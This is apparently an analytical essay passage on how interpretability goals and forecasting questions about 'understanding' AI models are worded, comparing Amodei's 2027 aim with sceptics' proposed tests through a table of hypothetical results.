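Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay describes several aims for interpretability, some much harder than others. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei would also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years it will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he calls an "MRI for AI". His long-run aim, which has no date, is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks, as well as the model's cognitive strengths. None of these aims requires a complete account of the network. The essay also says the field has been trying for years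 to create an MRI that would "fully reveal" a model's inner workings, which would require such an account.

The wording of the 2027 goal is imprecise. With ten equally common kinds of problem, one set of tools might detect six kinds 95% of the time and never detect the other four, while a second might detect every kind 60% of the time. The second finds slightly more problems overall (60% against 57%), but it detects nothing reliably, so only the first meets the goal as worded. A safety team might well prefer the second, particularly if the four kinds the first misses include sabotage. The goal also doesn't specify whether investigators may combine internal tools with ordinary testing, or how many false alarms they may raise. Nobody can calculate what counts as "most" of a real model's problems without knowing how many it has.

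Other researchers have named results that would impress them, and these have little in common with Amodei's goal. In the 2023 dialogue, the sceptics said they would be hugely impressed if someone could explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium so well that the model, running on the explanations, matched GPT-2 small. For a project on why models refuse requests, they proposed that researchers use their explanation to write prompts that look completely innocent but make the model refuse. The table shows how some invented results would fare:

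| Result | Wording it satisfies | Wording it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tools reliably find nine of the ten known kinds of flaw in a frontier model, but nobody can say how any of them works | Amodei's 2027 goal, if known kinds are what count | Gao's full understanding |
| GPT-2 medium, running on explanations of all its parts, matches GPT-2 small | The sceptics' test from 2023 | Amodei's 2027 goal, since the explanations might reveal no flaws and the model is old |
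| Researchers prove that a circuit never produces a forbidden word on one family of prompts | Somani's certification | Amodei's "brain scan" |
| Researchers write innocent-looking prompts that a model refuses, as their explanation predicted | The sceptics' test for refusals | Somani's certification, which has to cover every input in a set |

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about understanding a model has to solve the same problem in advance, because someone must eventually resolve the question as yes or no. Suppose the question is "Will researchers explain what 90% of the neurons in a large language model do before 2030?" If identifying one main job for a neuron is enough, Cammarata's figures might already justify a yes. If a description has to predict the neuron's activation on each token, or the model has to keep working when those predictions replace the real activations, the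 answer today is no. Two forecasters could give this question 80% and 5% while holding identical beliefs about neural networks, because they read the word "explain" differently.

A better question would specify the model, the test, the score to reach, the baseline to beat and who judges the result. For example, will people who read a published explanation of a particular model predict its behaviour on a new kind of input at least 20 percentage points more accurately than people who have seen only its past answers? Gao and Greenblatt could both bet on that, although Greenblatt could lose and still refuse to call the model understood.
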